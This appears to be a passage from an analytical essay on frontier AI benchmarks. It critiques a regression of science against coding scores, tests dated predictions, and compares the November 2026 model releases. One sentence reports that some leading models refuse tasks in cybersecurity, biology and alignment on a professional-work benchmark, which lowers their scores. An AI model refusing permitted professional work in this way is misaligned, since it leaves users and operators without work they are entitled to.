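Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looked for company differences with just two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified a model fixes real bugs in software projects, and GPQA Diamond has science questions. The sample was 34 models from ten companies, released between June 2024 and March 2026, and most of the scores were the companies' own. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.72, and the line that fits them best is

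GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

Amin uses a model's distance from this line to measure its specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6 in coding, so the line predicts 87.2 in science. Its actual science score was 74.1, which is 13.1 points below the line, and Amin reads this as a strong lean towards coding. On average, Google's main models are 5.5 points above the line, OpenAI's are 3.1 above, DeepSeek's are 1.9 above and Anthropic's are 6.9 below.

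Anthropic's position fits Epoch AI's second component, but its models vary a great deal. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are both about 13 points below the line, while Opus 4.5 is 0.9 below and Opus 4.6 is 3.5 above. Amin concludes that Anthropic shifted towards coding and then back. Model size is a simpler explanation, because Haiku and Sonnet are Anthropic's smaller models and may know less science. Reasoning effort also matters. Amin lists GPT-5.4 at two effort settings with the same coding score, but its science score is 7.8 points higher at the higher setting, which is more than half the 12.4-point gap between Google and Anthropic.

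Amin also fitted a separate line for each company. Google gained 1.15 points in science for each point in coding, and DeepSeek gained 0.23, a fivefold difference that Amin calls a measure of "recipe quality". Google's figure depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The slope for the other four Gemini models is 0.57, close to the 0.51 for the whole sample.

### Why the leaders look tied in coding

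In Amin's table, the top five coding models differ by 0.9 points in coding. Amin reports this spread as 1.3 points, compared with 9.1 points in science. The 1.3 figure is correct only if a sixth model, Sonnet 4.6, is included, and those six models differ by 20.2 points in science. Amin infers that SWE-bench Verified is becoming less able to distinguish the leading models.

However, choosing models for their high coding scores guarantees that those scores will be close together. The result reverses if the five best models in science are chosen instead, since they differ by 3.0 points in science and 4.6 in coding. Coding may still be nearer to its ceiling, because the five best coding models differ by only 0.9 points in coding, compared with 3.0 in science for the five best science models. But this contrast is much smaller than the original comparison implies.

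In the same table, coding and science correlate at only 0.21 among the 17 entries with coding scores above 74, compared with 0.72 in the full sample. The standard deviation of these entries' coding scores is about 12% of the full sample's. Applying Thorndike's formula in reverse to account for this narrower range predicts a correlation of 0.12, slightly below the observed one. With 17 entries the standard error is about 0.27, so a moderate separation of the two skills could go undetected, but the narrow range can explain the lower correlation without one.

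### Amin's dated predictions

Amin published seven predictions with deadlines and criteria for failure. One is that by December 2026 the top five coding models will be within 2 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified and more than 5 points apart on GPQA Diamond. The prediction fails if the spread on SWE-bench Verified exceeds 5 points.

Amin's own list of later releases already goes against this prediction. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored 87.6 in coding. With the April models included, the top five differ by 7.0 points in coding and 7.3 in science. Other models may close the gap before the deadline.

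Another prediction is that DeepSeek's next two releases will lean towards coding. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also released in April, was 2.3 points on the science side of the line, but the prediction covers only releases after May. A third is that Google's next two releases will stay more than 3 points on the science side. Google has since released several models, so anyone with their scores on both benchmarks could check this prediction. The remaining four predictions have deadlines between December 2026 and December 2027.

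Amin tested the fitted line on five models released after the data were collected. All five fell within the 95% prediction interval, which extends 16.2 points on either side of the line, but the interval is too wide for this to mean much. For a model that scores 80 in coding, it runs from 71 to 104, and the upper end exceeds the maximum score. The actual errors were much smaller, at most 2.9 points, but one of the five models, GLM-5.1, has exactly the same two scores as GLM-5, which was in the original sample.

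### A model with four abilities

A more elaborate analysis from September 2026 rebuilds Epoch AI's index with four abilities for each model instead of one. Each benchmark has four non-negative loadings, which determine how much each ability counts towards its scores. An S-shaped curve, whose minimum is the score expected from random guessing, turns the weighted sum of abilities into a score. The researchers also included groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

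They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on each one most exclusively.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old, nearly saturated tests |

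The four-ability model predicted left-out scores far better than a single index did. The log probabilities it gave to the actual scores added up to about 1,000 points more than the single index's, with a standard error of 33.

That is strong evidence against one scale for all the test-takers, but people probably account for part of the gain. Highly educated people outside their own field score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, below chance, while science graduates score 98% on ARC-AGI. Many AI models have the opposite profile, so no single scale can rank both groups. The researchers also treated each effort setting as a separate test-taker, so when they left out one score, the same model's scores at other settings remained in the data. A richer profile can make better use of those scores.

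A separate agentic ability is also compatible with a general factor. The analysis includes four abilities but no general one, so a model that is good at everything has high values on all four. So although parallel analysis kept only one factor in Zhu's data, those data may have the same structure as these.

The data are very sparse for a model this complex. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and a typical test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of abilities. The runs still disagreed when the researchers required, for example, that experts be at least as good as generalists at everything. They agreed only after the researchers also assumed that each release in a model family tends to improve on the previous one. With three abilities and the same assumptions, two of twelve runs still found a different solution.

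Even in the final version, four of the ten runs place people and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six. For those models, only the placement on agentic ability differs. Both groups of runs place the leading models in the same positions, although the assumption about model families partly determines a leading model's position when it is new and has few scores.

### Where the leaders change places

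Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, using the same curve as its earlier general index:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply its scores rise with capability, from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with 160 overall, but less well in other fields. The method can show whether a company's models are consistently better in one field than in another. It can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in coding, because it scales every field to grow at the same overall pace.

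Claude models are specialized in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations they did better in software engineering than their general index predicts. Errors specific to one model's scores would not repeat from one generation to the next, so this pattern is better evidence of specialization than any comparison of two models.

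The weakness in mathematics has been less persistent. By May 2026, the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point of their general index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) then reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. In early 2026, Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier. Epoch AI ran these tests itself, with the same harness for each model.

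OpenAI regained the lead in mathematics in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record score of 170 in mathematics for GPT-6 Astra. In software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167, although OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. On the general index, Astra scores 166 and Fable 5.1 scores 164. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

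The two-point difference in the general index is too small to rank the models with confidence. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Fable 5.1 at 166, up two points in five weeks and level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's index, like the forecaster's broader one, can shift when results for other models come in. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialized models may get a low value, so a list of the top models on the index may leave out some of the strongest specialists.

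The choice of benchmarks has a larger effect. In Artificial Analysis' comparison of effort settings, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at their highest. On a newer version of the company's index, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version with 59 and came first on four of its nine tests, including one of factual knowledge. But it was behind Opus 5.5 in programming, and behind Grok 4.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Wonder in knowledge work, although Muse Wonder was nine points below it overall.

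### The releases of November 2026

Four new flagship models came out within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026): Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Fable 5.2 soon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

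In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) independently tested the new models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering, and found a different order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although its work in software engineering was poor. GPT-6 Astra had the same relative weakness in Epoch AI's index, so two organizations have found it, each in a different version of the model.

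Most of the other comparisons come from developers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists results from Anthropic's launch, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) lists OpenAI's.

| Test | Kind of work | Results | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPx | 11 professional fields | GPT-6.2 Astra 19.3%, Fable 5.2 16.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9%, Gemini 4 Neon 10.1% | independent |
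| FrontierSWE v2 | agentic coding | Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% | Anthropic |
| AutomationBench | business workflows | Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, Fable 5.2 51.4%, GPT-6 Astra 41.4% | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific research with tools | Mythos 5.2 74.6%, GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8% | Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam | professional tasks with several steps | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 | OpenAI |

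All five tests involve agentic work, but the leader changes from one to another. Gemini 4 Carbon is 4.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra in coding and 12.5 points ahead in business workflows. Anthropic published the business workflows result even though a rival came first, which makes it more credible than most launch figures. If agentic skill were a single specialization, the same model should lead most of these tests. Companies seem instead to be specializing in particular kinds of agentic work.

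Chance can explain the smaller gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are 2.9 points apart on GDPx, but with 206 tasks, the chance error in that difference is up to 3.8 points. Astra's 8.4-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is more than twice its chance error.

Safety rules also affect these comparisons by creating score differences that matter to customers but do not reflect differences in ability. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers their scores on GDPx. Gemini 4 Neon is the best model in biology on that test, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because the other companies' models refuse some tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5.2's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

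The same models can also score too similarly on a very hard test to be ranked. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two then at the top of its index.

One result from Anthropic's launch resembles the test that Epoch AI proposed for its two explanations. On RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for, as one would expect in the deep world. But GPT-6 Astra scores less than half as much as Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo despite being close to it in agentic coding, and a single underlying ability would not easily produce that gap. Outsiders would need to know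 what robotics data each company used in training before counting the result as evidence for either explanation.
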